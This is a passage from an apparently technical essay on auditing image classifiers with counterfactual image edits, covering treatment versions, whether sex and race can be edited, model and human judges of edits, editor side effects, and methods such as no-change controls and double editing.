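VanderWeele and Hernan prove that the usual estimate of an average effect is still meaningful when a treatment has different versions. It compares the average outcome if everyone received the treatment, each in the version they would have got, with the corresponding average for the control. In an audit, the editor determines which version each image gets, so the estimate depends on both the classifier and the editor. Two auditors who send the same request to different editors may therefore get different averages without either being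 wrong.

VanderWeele and Hernan also warn against blanket statements such as "treatment is on average better than control", since their truth depends on how often each version of the treatment occurs. With editor 1, grass raises the cow score on average, but dry pasture lowers it. A service for farmers in a dry region would mostly receive pictures of dry pasture, which editor 1 rarely makes. Reporting a separate effect for each kind of grass lets readers weight the effects by how often they expect each kind to appear.

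The photograph can also influence which version the editor makes. The editor may put Highland cattle on a moor and dairy cows on a lawn. If the classifier responds more strongly to lawns than to moors, the auditor will find a larger grass effect for dairy cows and may conclude that the classifier treats the breeds differently. Lundberg lists this among the consequences of ignoring versions: different treatments can look like one treatment with different effects.

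Removing grass avoids part of the problem. If the auditor starts with photographs taken on grass and replaces the ground with one particular kind of sand, the original photographs already contain the different kinds of grass in their real proportions. VanderWeele and Hernan treat the equivalent medical case separately, because the effect on people who received a treatment is easier to estimate when the control has only one version. The choice of replacement still matters. The horses, for example, scored differently against a grey background, among trees and by the sea.

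Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem of causal inference. Lundberg describes Pearl's opposing view that a correct causal diagram cannot contain hidden versions, so any vagueness shows that the diagram is too coarse. In the model of the cow pictures, x = g(A, B, e) gives exactly one picture for each setting of its inputs, so the kind of grass has to be part of A or B. On either view, the auditor has to name the kind of grass.

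### Can anyone edit a person's sex or race?

With sex and race, some critics doubt that there is any such change to make. Holland's slogan from 1986 was "no causation without manipulation". He contrasted the statement that a student did well in an exam because she is a woman with the statement that she did well because her teacher coached her. Someone could have withheld the coaching. His argument runs:

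1. A cause is something that the same unit could have received at another value, at least in an imagined experiment.
2. Nobody could give the same person another sex or race.
3. Sex and race are therefore not causes.

Many researchers reject the premise that a variable must be open to intervention to be a cause. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that obesity, high blood pressure and male gender could then no longer be causes of disease. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* replies that the imagined intervention has to be specific but need not be humanly possible. Pearl goes further in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* and counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it. By this definition sex is a cause, because hormone levels and height depend on it.

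An auditor who edits the portrait and not the person can leave this open, but still has to say what it means for a portrait to show a different sex, which is where a newer objection applies. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made it in 2020 against the causal diagrams used in research on fair algorithms:

1. A diagram with an arrow from sex to other variables treats sex as a trait that a person has on its own, which then brings about such things as choice of occupation.
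2. An intervention switches that trait and leaves the rest of the diagram's mechanisms as they were.
3. Many of the supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category, so they cannot come apart from it.
4. The diagram's "effect of sex" therefore does not measure anything.

The first two steps describe how causal models work, and few users of the models would dispute them. The argument depends mainly on the claim that the supposed effects of a category are part of the category. For example, moving diagonally is part of what makes a chess piece a bishop, not a result of being one, so nobody could measure the effect of being a bishop while holding the way the piece moves fixed.

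An instruction to turn a man into a woman "while keeping other attributes unchanged" raises the same difficulty. The editor has to keep or change the person's hair, makeup, earrings, clothes, eyebrows and jaw. The picture hardly changes if it keeps them all, but if it changes them all, the auditor has altered half a dozen features and treated them as one. The objection is more convincing for makeup than for the jaw, whose shape depends partly on hormones. Someone who defines sex biologically can reject the third step and edit only bodily signs. But the "male" and "female" labels in many face collections record annotators' impressions, which depend partly on hair and makeup.

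Age is less controversial, since everyone has been younger and it is easy to imagine the same person at another age. But "old" covers a range of ages. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a similar problem in a study of 229 older adults that measured loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80. Dividing them at 35 gives an estimated effect of high loneliness on later depressive symptoms of 2.44 points on a 60-point scale. Even if the study had controlled for everything relevant, this would only estimate the effect of drawing each person's loneliness at random from the levels found above 35 rather than below it. An age edit from "young" to "old" similarly averages over whichever ages the editor picks. An auditor can avoid this by making a series of faces that viewers would place at 30, 50 and 70, and reporting the score for each.

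### Perceived traits and bundles of traits

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. In their death penalty examples, the treatment happens when a decision-maker, such as a prosecutor, first perceives the defendant's race. Everything already settled at that moment, including the facts of the crime, can stay fixed without contradiction. The experiment with "John" and "Jennifer" on identical résumés also changes what the reader believes about the applicant's sex, not the sex itself. *Causal Inference* similarly defines the treatment for an employer who sees an applicant's photograph as "obesity as perceived by the employer", so how the applicant came to be obese may not matter.

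Defining the edited attribute as perceived gender suits image classifiers, which receive only the image. It also lets an auditor test whether an edit worked by asking people whether the face looks like a woman's. The perception has to be that of human viewers, since a smile detector may not distinguish between men and women internally.

If the treatment is perceived sex or race, the results apply only to pictures that a certain group of viewers reads in a certain way, not to sex or race as such. Viewers in another country might read the pictures differently. Greiner and Rubin's timing of treatment also fits portraits badly. A prosecutor's file contains facts that existed before anyone saw the defendant, but a classifier receives the face, hair and clothes at once, so the auditor still has to decide which of these belong to the treatment. There are also many ways to make a face look like a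 woman's, so the treatment still has multiple versions.

In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered another answer for race, which they described as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, name and neighbourhood, many of which a researcher can vary separately. The researcher can show decision-makers a single racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. An auditor working with portraits would edit skin tone, hair texture and clothing one at a time. Each edit has a clear meaning that viewers can check. "Darkening the skin lowered the score by 0.05" can be true even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, because it does not require that anyone can change race on its own.

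Editing one element of race at a time can miss the effect of race as a whole. A classifier might lower its score by 0.2 when a face has both dark skin and tightly curled hair, but not when it has only one of them. Darkening the skin of people with straight hair would then have no effect, and neither would curling the hair of people with light skin, so an auditor who made these edits separately would find nothing. Detecting the joint effect requires testing every combination, which for five elements means 32 pictures of each face. The 2020 experiment with synthetic faces found that skin tone made no consistent difference to errors, but that is little evidence about race beyond skin tone.

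I think the two answers work best together, with the auditor naming the elements that the edit may change and viewers judging what the result conveys. An auditor who then says that the classifier discriminates by race is also making a claim about which elements make up race, which measurements on edited pictures cannot settle.

### What viewers see in the edited pictures

Denton and colleagues used edits of this kind in 2019 to test a smile classifier. They trained an image generator on CelebA, the face dataset also used to train the classifier. They then used CelebA's labels to find directions in the generator's latent space for attributes such as youth and makeup. The 2020 synthetic-face study also found such directions, but from new ratings. Denton and colleagues moved faces along one direction at a time and recorded the average change in the smile score and how often the classifier's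 answer flipped. Several attributes other than the smile affected the answer.

Those edits are named after the labels. Moving a face in the "young" direction adds whatever distinguishes the faces that CelebA marks as young, which among celebrities may include more than smooth skin. The direction is built to match the label, so agreement with the label cannot show that a person would call the new face younger. A person has to look at the face to judge that.

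Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, asked people on a large scale. Face recognition systems decide whether two pictures show the same person, and the study aimed to find out whether race and gender affect their errors. The researchers built their test as follows:

1. They generated 100,000 random faces, labelled them by race and gender with a publicly available classifier, and found the editing directions from these labels.
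2. They turned each of 1,000 starting faces into six: a man and a woman, each in a White, a Black and an East Asian version. One annotator kept the 300 sets that looked realistic and matched the intended groups, and a program picked the 100 with the most varied face shapes.
3. They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces, which gave 10,200 pictures.
4. They formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

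Nine people rated each picture and each pair, for a total of 555,000 ratings. For single pictures, they judged skin type, gender, age, expression and whether the face looked fake. Their answers agreed well with what the edits were meant to do, and they rated more than 70% of the pictures in every group as real or probably real. The researchers did not ask about pose or lighting, which they could control more precisely.

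Liang and colleagues also used the ratings of pairs as the correct answer on whether two faces show the same person, since generated faces have no real identities to check against. For each pair, they dropped the two highest and two lowest of the nine ratings and averaged the other five.

The study tested three research models, all of which made the fewest errors on white faces. When the pose changed, one model did much worse on Black women than on other groups, and when age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting produced fairly similar errors across groups. The models date from before 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but the study's method of checking its edits still applies.

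That check is stronger for some attributes than for others, because the many annotators rated skin type, not race. Their ratings are good evidence of whether a face became darker, but little evidence of whether it now looks East Asian. Only the annotator who selected the starting faces judged race directly, so the finding about East Asian faces relies on that one person and on the classifier that supplied the labels.

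Liang and colleagues raise two further doubts about their annotators. People recognise faces from their own group better, and the researchers could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world, although the ratings showed no sign of this bias. Annotators might also have matched faces by hair, since faces from the same starting point often have nearly the same hairstyle. When the researchers removed the hair from the pictures, the models' errors followed similar trends.

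### A second model as the judge

Collecting half a million ratings is expensive, which makes it tempting to have another model do the checking. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) used models for most of the checking in *Cultural Counterfactuals*. They built nearly 60,000 images to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each set shows the same generated person in different religious, national or economic settings. An editing model placed the person into real photographs of these settings, which people had labelled. They used real photographs because generated ones contained errors, such as Christian crosses on some mosques.

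Each picture had to pass two tests. Its CLIP similarity to each of its two sources had to reach a minimum, which caught pictures where the person or the setting had vanished. Then a program cut the person out again, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, had to name the setting from what was left. Removing the person is sensible because the model could otherwise guess the setting from the person's looks. Howard and colleagues regenerated each failed picture up to five times. They report that a separate study with human raters confirmed that the procedure deals with the most common faults.

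The same model had screened the photographs of settings before any editing. It rejected 3.3% of the religious settings, 11.8% of the national ones and 69.4% of the economic ones. Most of the rejected economic settings were middle- and high-income scenes, which such models tend to misclassify as poorer. These photographs had human labels, so the screening removed pictures whose labels were probably right. The remaining "high income" pictures show the kind of wealth that a vision-language model recognises. A model under test that recognises wealth by the same signs may respond more strongly to these pictures than to the full range of wealthy homes.

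Howard and colleagues checked whether their choice of judge mattered by adding four more models on a sample of 5,600 images. A panel of all five would have kept 97% of the source photographs that the single model kept, and 94.2% of the final pictures. The judges therefore agree about the pictures that passed, but this doesn't show that the others were rejected correctly, and five models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

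A judge can also share a shortcut with the classifier under test. Suppose both learned from photographs in which nearly all grass was green and little else on the ground was. The judge then answers "grass" whenever the ground is green, and the cow classifier adds 0.3 to its score for green ground and nothing for grass as such. An editor makes 100 pictures from photographs taken on sand:

| Edited picture | Number | Shows grass? | Judge's answer | Effect on cow score |
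|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lawn | 60 | Yes | Grass | +0.3 |
| Sand tinted green | 20 | No | Grass | +0.3 |
| Dry pasture | 20 | Yes | No grass | 0 |

The judge passes 80 pictures, and 80 pictures in the full set show grass, so the pass rate looks accurate. But 20 of the pictures it passes contain no grass, and it rejects every dry pasture, although those do show grass. The auditor therefore reports that grass raises the cow score by 0.3, when the average over the pictures that show grass is 0.225. The auditor also misses that the classifier relies on colour, which the dry pastures would have revealed.

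To check whether the judge is responding to a cue such as green color rather than to grass itself, the auditor can run it on real photographs that have only one of the two, such as dry pastures and green carpets. People should also look at samples of both the pictures the judge passed and those it rejected. It helps to ask them what covers the ground, without mentioning grass, because a leading question invites agreement.

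An auditor who knows how many edits failed can correct for them. If a share s of the edits succeeded and the failed ones left the score as it was, then

measured average = s × average effect where the edit succeeded

so a measured average of 0.20 with 80% success implies an effect of 0.25. Medical trials use the same reasoning for patients who do not take their medicine. The alternative, dropping the failures, measures the effect only on photographs that are easy to edit.

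The correction works only if failed edits have no effect. The tinted sand failed as grass but still changed a feature that the classifier uses. Across all 100 pictures the average change is 0.24, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.30, the same wrong answer that the judge produced.

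## Whether an edit changes anything else

An editor can put convincing grass under a cow and still spoil the audit, because the classifier scores the whole picture. If the editor also blurs the cow's coat, the change in the score includes the effect of the blur. Side effects have three main sources:

- The software leaves traces, such as smoother textures across the whole picture.
- The generator has learned that certain attributes go together, so it changes one when the user asks for another.
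- The edit damages the object that defines the label, for example by redrawing the cow without an ear.

### Edits that should change nothing

The traces are easiest to see in a no-change edit, in which the auditor tells the editor to alter nothing in a photograph, then runs the model on the result. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports this control for 500 pictures. The study mainly tests whether vision-language models' explanations include the things in a picture that affect their answers. The researchers had an editing model remove one object from each picture and measured how much the answer changed. For the control, they gave the same editor the same pictures and told it to preserve the content.

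They measured the movement as

shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. A shift of 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, either answered first and then explained, or reasoned first and then answered.

| Order | Edit | Mean shift | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | No change | 0.035 | 3.6% |
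| Answer first | Object removed | 0.096 | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first | No change | 0.079 | 8.0% |
| Reasoning first | Object removed | 0.138 | 13.8% |

Removing an object shifted the model's answers more than no-change edits did. The difference was about 0.06 whether the model answered first or reasoned first, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the no-change edits alone produced more than a third of the full shift when the model answered first and more than half when it reasoned first. These figures come from one model and one editor.

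Because the shifts are unsigned, subtracting the no-change shift from the edited picture's shift does not isolate the effect of the object. Suppose removing the object lowers the probability of "yes" by 0.10 and the editor's traces raise it by 0.06. The edited picture then shows a shift of 0.04 and the no-change edit a shift of 0.06, so subtracting gives 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. Signed differences give the correct effect, −0.04 − 0.06 = −0.10.

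A no-change shift near zero doesn't show that real edits change only what they are meant to. When asked to change nothing, an editor may return almost the same pixels, whereas a request for sand makes it redraw half the picture. Replacing grass may also alter other attributes the generator associates with it, which a no-change edit is unlikely to do. The researchers acknowledge that the control cannot prove any individual edit free of artifacts.

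### Attributes that change together

The pacemaker that vanished from an X-ray when the caption said the heart was no longer enlarged is a side effect of learned associations. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe a related fault that occurs even when the user has listed the other attributes and asked the generator to keep them. It comes from the exaggeration that diffusion models use to make a description take effect:

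ε = ε(∅) + ω × (ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here ε(c) and ε(∅) are the noise predictions with the description c and with an empty one, and ω is a weight, with no exaggeration at ω = 1. The description covers every listed attribute, so if a user ages a smiling man, c is "old, male, smiling" and a large ω exaggerates all three. In Xia and colleagues' examples, an edit meant only to add a smile also made the person look older and put glasses on them. In mammograms, an edit to breast density also added circular skin markers.

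Their remedy is to split the description into the attributes that should change, c₁, and those that should stay the same, c₂, and to give each part its own weight:

ε = ε(∅) + ω₁ × (ε(c₁) − ε(∅)) + ω₂ × (ε(c₂) − ε(∅))

One study ran a classifier for each attribute and compared its AUC on the edited pictures with that on pictures edited at ω = 1. If the AUC for race rises after an edit to sex, the edit has made signs of race easier to detect. On chest X-rays, editing the patient's sex with a single weight raised the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same by 10.7 points. With separate weights, that AUC rose by 0.6 points, and the AUC for sex still rose by 7.6.

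This fault makes men look more male and women more female, which would push a gender-sensitive score in opposite directions. If the test set has equal numbers of men and women, these shifts may roughly cancel in the average effect, but they would still inflate the mean absolute effect and the flip rate. If the set is 80% men, they would not cancel in the average effect either.

Xia and colleagues' figures leave out any changes the edits already made at ω = 1. They also cover only the listed attributes, which for the X-rays were race, sex and disease, so a lost pacemaker would not show up in them.

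In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) tested whether adding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays also changed a classifier's predictions for 14 other findings. Several editors added the fluid to 240 real X-rays in 20 steps, and a fixed radiology classifier gave every picture a probability for each of the 14 findings. The drift of a finding is the average absolute change in its probability from the original picture over the 20 steps. One editor used only the gradient of the fluid score. Zhou's constrained version also counteracted any change in the 14 probabilities from their starting values.

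| Editor | Correlation of step with fluid score | Median drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid score only | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Constrained | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Text prompt | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Without the constraint, the findings most strongly associated with fluid in the original X-rays, such as swelling of the lung tissue, tended to drift most, while fractures hardly drifted. When Zhou dropped the constraint on swelling, median drift rose by 0.17, compared with 0.01 for fractures. An editor without the constraint therefore brings back part of the confounding that the auditor was trying to avoid.

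The pattern of drift is more trustworthy than the reported sizes. A probability cannot change by more than 1, yet the study reports 90th-percentile drift of 1.30 for the text prompt and 1.55 for InstructPix2Pix. Either the numbers are on a different scale from the definition or they contain an error. The same classifier also steers the constrained editor and measures its drift, so that editor's drift is low partly because the method was built to minimise it.

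Human judgement gives some independent support. Two radiology trainees, who did not know the intended order, sorted the pictures in 30 series from each of three editors by severity. Their order matched the intended order best for the constrained editor (a rank correlation of 0.61, against 0.47 for the editor that used only the fluid score), but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Zhou also saw InstructPix2Pix distort ribs and remove organs. None of the 14 findings describes a missing organ, so drift can miss this damage unless it triggers another label. If an editor replaces the grass and also mangles the cow's head, a lower cow score may be the right response to the new picture, but an auditor would take it as evidence that the classifier relies on grass. In the object-removal study, three annotators judged 60 edited pairs, and in about 14% of their judgements the question no longer made sense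 for the edited picture.

### How large the bias is, and which way it points

Suppose grass raises the cow score by 0.10, but the editor also smooths every picture it edits, which lowers the score by 0.06 regardless of the edit. The original photographs are not smoothed, so the error depends on which picture in the pair was edited. The measured effect of grass would be 0.04 if the editor added grass and 0.16 if it removed grass.

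- If the auditor adds grass to photographs taken on sand, the measured effect is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04.
- If the auditor removes grass from photographs that have it, the edited picture loses 0.10 for the grass and 0.06 for the smoothing, so the measured effect is 0.16.
- If 25% of the photographs have grass, the estimate over the whole set is 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.07.

In general, with p for the share of photographs that have the attribute and d for the loss from editing,

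measured average = true average + d × (2p − 1)

The bias vanishes when exactly half the photographs have the attribute. It is largest when the auditor only adds or only removes the attribute, and using more photographs does not reduce it. It can also make an attribute appear to matter when the classifier ignores it. For example, if the classifier ignored grass but any edit lowered its score by 0.06, grass would appear to lower the score by 0.06 when the auditor added it and to raise the score by 0.06 when the auditor removed it.

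If adding grass raises a classifier's score by 0.04 but removing it lowers the score by 0.16, the editor may be changing something else that affects the score. The classifier could also respond more strongly to grass in the photographs that already have it, which would give the same two numbers. An auditor can separate these explanations by running the editor without changing the content and recording whether the score rises or falls. If this no-change edit lowers the score by 0.06, comparing each edited picture with its no-change version instead of the original gives an effect of 0.10 in both directions. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the editor leaves the same traces whether or not it changes anything.

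### Editing twice

A method developed for text avoids that assumption by using a real edit on both sides of the comparison. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) studies what reward models respond to. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train language models. Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite each reply to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, and found that it also made changes they hadn't asked for, such as correcting typing errors.

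Their solution is to rewrite the rewritten text back again and compare the two rewrites. Applied to pictures, with e(x, a) for the picture that the editor returns when asked to set the attribute to a, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For a photograph that has grass, remove it to get x′ = e(x, 0), then put grass back to get x″ = e(x′, 1). Record f(x″) − f(x′).
2. For a photograph that lacks grass, add it to get x′ = e(x, 1), then take it away to get x″ = e(x′, 0). Record f(x′) − f(x″).
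3. Average the differences within each group. This gives the effect on images that have the attribute and the effect on images that lack it.
4. Combine the two averages in proportion to the sizes of the groups to get the average effect.

The estimate doesn't use the classifier's score for the original photograph. The example with the smoothing editor shows why this helps. Suppose a cow would score 0.50 on sand and 0.60 on grass without smoothing.

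| | Photograph on sand | Photograph on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After one edit | 0.54 (grass) | 0.44 (sand) |
| After two edits, if smoothing happens only once | 0.44 (sand) | 0.54 (grass) |
| After two edits, if each costs 0.06 | 0.38 (sand) | 0.48 (grass) |

If a second edit cannot make a smooth picture any smoother, both edited pictures are damaged equally, and the difference between them is 0.10 in each column, which is the true effect. If the second edit does another 0.06 of damage, the photographs on sand give 0.54 − 0.38 = 0.16 and those on grass give 0.48 − 0.44 = 0.04. The ordinary edited pair has the same errors with the groups exchanged. With grass in 25% of the photographs, editing twice gives an estimate of 0.13, which is 0.03 too high, while the ordinary pair gives 0.07, which is 0.03 too low.

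The auditor can tell which case applies by comparing the twice-edited picture with the original, since both have the same ground. The same loss as from a single no-change edit suggests that the damage stops after one pass, and twice that loss suggests that it accumulates.

### What the method assumes

Reber and colleagues divide the features of a text into the attribute itself (A), the features that rewriting always preserves (B), and the features that it may disturb (V).

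The first condition requires the rewriter to draw V at random from one fixed distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute. An editor that always smooths the image satisfies this, and so does one that smooths at random, as long as it smooths equally often when adding grass and when removing it. The condition also excludes damage that accumulates from one pass to the next, because both passes must draw from the same distribution.

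The second concerns the model that gives the scores. Its score must split into a sum:

f = f₁(A, B) + f₂(V)

The loss from smoothing must therefore be the same on grass and on sand.

Given these assumptions, bounded scores, and a random sample that can include texts with and without the attribute, their theorem says that the estimates of all three effects are unbiased and that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of texts grows. The proof is short. For a text that has the attribute, the expected difference between the second and first rewrite is

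f₁(1, B) − f₁(0, B) + E[f₂(V″)] − E[f₂(V′)]

where V′ and V″ are the disturbed features after the first and second rewrite. They come from the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel. What is left is the effect of the attribute, and because the score is a sum, that effect is the same for the original text, whatever its V.

Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, showing that imperfect rewrites give the right answer in at least some cases. The sum is a demanding condition for image classifiers, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a cow that already scores 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01. Blur may also make the background matter more, because the coat is harder to see. If grass adds 0.10 to the score of a sharp picture and 0.25 to that of a smoothed one, editing twice gives 0.25, which is the correct effect for smoothed pictures but not for photographs.

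### The tests on text

Reber and colleagues first tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typing errors only to the reviews that start with a vowel. In one example, the original scored −7.6, a rewrite starting with a consonant scored −5.6, and a second rewrite, again starting with a vowel, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, but the whole difference comes from the typing errors, which the rewrite removed. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As the researchers raised the share of misspelt words, both the difference between the vowel and consonant groups and the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

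The second test used a sentiment classifier instead of the reward model to measure whether longer reviews get more positive scores. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which the link between length and sentiment ranged from none to perfect. The difference in scores between long and short reviews closely followed the strength of that link. The estimate from single rewrites was near zero but became more negative as the link grew stronger, and the estimate from double rewrites did not change.

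In both tests the true effect is zero or close to it, so they show that the method does not find effects where there are none. They are weaker evidence that it measures the size of a real effect correctly. A third test used helpfulness, which should raise a reward model's score, and varied how often helpful replies were also complex. The estimate from two rewrites stayed nearly constant, as it should, but the estimate from a single rewrite was nearly as stable, and the true effect is unknown.

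For reward models in actual use, comparing groups of replies gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than rewriting replies twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

### Editing pictures twice

Reber and colleagues worked only with text, and their assumptions are harder to meet with images. Once a language model has corrected the spelling, the next pass has nothing left to correct, but an image editor may lose a little detail every time. In that case, the two directions give 0.16 and 0.04.

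Learned associations are a more serious obstacle because they depend on the direction of the edit. The editor that removed the grass also turned a quarter of the cows away, which made an effect of 0.10 look like 0.15. If it turns those cows side-on again when it adds grass, editing twice also gives 0.15. The method cancels changes the editor makes on every pass, but not changes it makes only when it adds grass.

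The second edit also changes which version of the attribute the auditor tests. After both edits, a photograph taken in a dry pasture shows the kind of grass the editor generates, so the edited photographs lose the natural mix of grasses in the originals.

Xia and colleagues also edit pictures and then edit them back, but they use the result to judge the editor. They compare the returned picture with the original, pixel by pixel and with a learned measure of visual similarity. With a single weight, the errors on faces grew with the exaggeration, and separate weights reduced them. A low error doesn't prove that the edit changed only the named attribute. For example, an editor that adds a beard when it lengthens a man's hair, and removes the beard when it shortens the hair, would still return the original face perfectly.

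### The same edit somewhere else

If the attribute occupies a small region, the auditor can repeat the edit in a place where it should not matter. To test whether a heart classifier relies on a pacemaker, for example, the auditor can erase the pacemaker, then erase a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the chest with the same tool. If the first edit lowers the score by 0.16 and the second by 0.06, the difference of 0.10 is a better estimate of the pacemaker's effect than 0.16.

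Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, built a test of medical models on this design. The models answer questions such as "Is there a polyp?" about a picture from which an inpainting program has erased the polyp. In the control picture, the program fills the same shape at a random place on the tissue and leaves the polyp intact. The measure is

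gap = P(no finding | lesion erased) − P(no finding | control edit)

where "no finding" includes answers that refer the case to a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and a model that reacts only to signs of editing scores about zero.

Nine commercial models from autumn 2026 had gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. A small model that Gurram trained on such pictures reached 0.76. After an edit with an unfamiliar tool, a model trained without the control edits wrongly denied 43% of intact lesions. Training with the control edits reduced that share to between 16% and 23%, which suggests that a model can learn to treat traces of editing as a sign that the lesion is gone.

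A patch far from the lesion may matter less than a patch on it, so Gurram added a control that fills a ring of the same area, starting two pixels outside the lesion, and leaves the lesion unchanged. Gurram found no sign that the trained model relied on the edit's location.

A good result on a matched control does not show that the erasure worked. Two trainee physicians could not tell edited pictures from untouched ones, yet they still saw the finding in 54.7% of their readings of pictures from which it had been erased. Subtracting the control's effect also assumes that the tool's traces affect the classifier equally in both places. Finally, the design needs a second place to put the mask, and there is none when the edit changes grass that fills half the picture or makes a face look older.

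### Counting the pixels that changed

When the edit should stay inside a known region, a program can measure how much changed outside it. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, check every edited picture this way before they use it to test vision-language models:

1. One program finds the object that the instruction names and another outlines it. The outline grows slightly to allow for its edge.
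2. A third program aligns the edited picture with the original, because editors sometimes shift the whole image a little.
3. Each pixel counts as changed if its colour, its edges or the structure around it differ by more than a threshold.
4. The pair passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did.

A pair that fails gets one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of the failures. Ding and colleagues exclude the rest.

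The 30% limit is generous. In a picture of one million pixels where the object covers 100,000, an edit could change 15,000 pixels of the object and 250,000 elsewhere. That is 15% of the object and 28% of the rest, so the pair passes, although 94% of the changed pixels lie outside the object. The object-removal study applies stricter rules, rejecting a pair if more than 20% of the whole picture changed or if fewer than half of the changed pixels fall on the object. This pair would fail both tests.

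The main problem is that the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of their influence, and stricter thresholds do not solve it. A pacemaker or an earring can take up less than 1% of a picture, so an edit that accidentally removes one can pass either test. Both tests also miss changes inside the object's outline. They can also reject a good edit, which may have to change pixels outside the object, for example to remove its shadow.

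The auditor can measure the effect of outside changes more directly by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the outline and running the classifier again. If the score moves by 0.05, those changes had shifted it by about 0.05, however few pixels they involved. The copying can leave a seam, so doing the same to a no-change edit gives a useful comparison.

### Cases where the answer is known

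The remaining check tests the editor and the measurement together on a case with a known answer. The attribute must have a large effect in a positive test and no effect in a null test. Goyal and colleagues proposed one test of each kind for their generator. The estimate was 0.152 in their positive test, where the largest possible value was 0.2, and 0.003 in their null test.

The positive result shows that the test can detect an effect, but that it may understate one. A figure like 0.152 could come from a generator that changed the attribute fully in only three quarters of the pictures or from a classifier that responds imperfectly, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

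A null result near zero suggests that the editor leaves no traces that affect every classifier, but a side effect can change the scores of one classifier and not another. For example, an editor that softens fur would pass a null test with a classifier that relies only on the colour of the sky, but would then take 0.06 off the score of a cow classifier that relies on coats. The average can also be near zero because large changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the auditor should also check the spread of the individual differences.

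Traces can also cancel when the generator makes both pictures of a pair, because both then carry the same traces, much as in the edit-twice method. A null test on such pairs gives little evidence about an audit that compares a generated picture with a real photograph. Goyal and colleagues got generally less accurate estimates from pairs that mixed the two. A null test should therefore use the same kind of pair, the same editor and, if possible, the same classifier as the audit. An auditor can run such a test by asking the editor to change only an attribute that the classifier cannot plausibly use, such as the colour of a small object in a corner.

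## Whether results on edited images hold for real ones

An editor can pass all of these checks and still produce scenes that would not appear in real photographs. If it replaces the pasture under a cow with open sea, it removes the grass and leaves the cow intact, but the classifier's training data probably contained no cows in open water. A lower score could mean that the classifier depends on grass to recognise a cow, or only that the combination is new.

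### Missing grass or a strange place

Statisticians have a condition for this, called overlap. Both values of the attribute have to occur together with every setting b of the other attributes:

0 < P(A=1 | B=b) < 1

An auditor can get a classifier's score for any image, whereas a medical researcher may have no data on some cases. If every patient over 80 in a hospital's records received a drug, for example, the researcher has to extrapolate from younger patients to estimate how those over 80 do without it. But a classifier's scores on images unlike its training data are hard to interpret, because two classifiers that agree on images like the training data can disagree widely on others.

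Suppose two classifiers score the same cow on three kinds of ground:

| Ground | Cows there in the training data | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | Most | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Dirt road | Some | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Open sea | None | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Replacing the pasture with sea lowers both classifiers' scores by 0.49, but replacing it with a dirt road shows that only the second classifier relies on grass. The first classifier's score falls because of the sea. The replacement background should be one where cows are about as common as other animals. A barn would be a poor choice because a classifier may have learned that barns predict cows, so its score could stay high even if it also relies on grass.

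Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much accuracy drops for unusual combinations. They tested versions of CLIP, the network that matches pictures to phrases, trained on 400 million captioned pictures. For each pair of words they computed the pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(c₁, c₂) / (P(c₁) × P(c₂))]

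The numerator is how often the two words share a caption, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. If 1% of captions mention cows and 10% mention the sea, both would appear in 0.1% of captions by chance. If the actual figure is 0.02%, the ratio is 0.2 and the PMI is negative. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps a pair from counting as unusual just because one of its words is rare.

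In the first experiment, Qu and Xie paired objects that CLIP had to recognise with other objects, making 200,000 pairs. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator drew it. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest network (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8). The generator probably learned from captions similar to those CLIP learned from, so it may also draw unusual pairs less well, although Qu and Xie found its pictures of them realistic.

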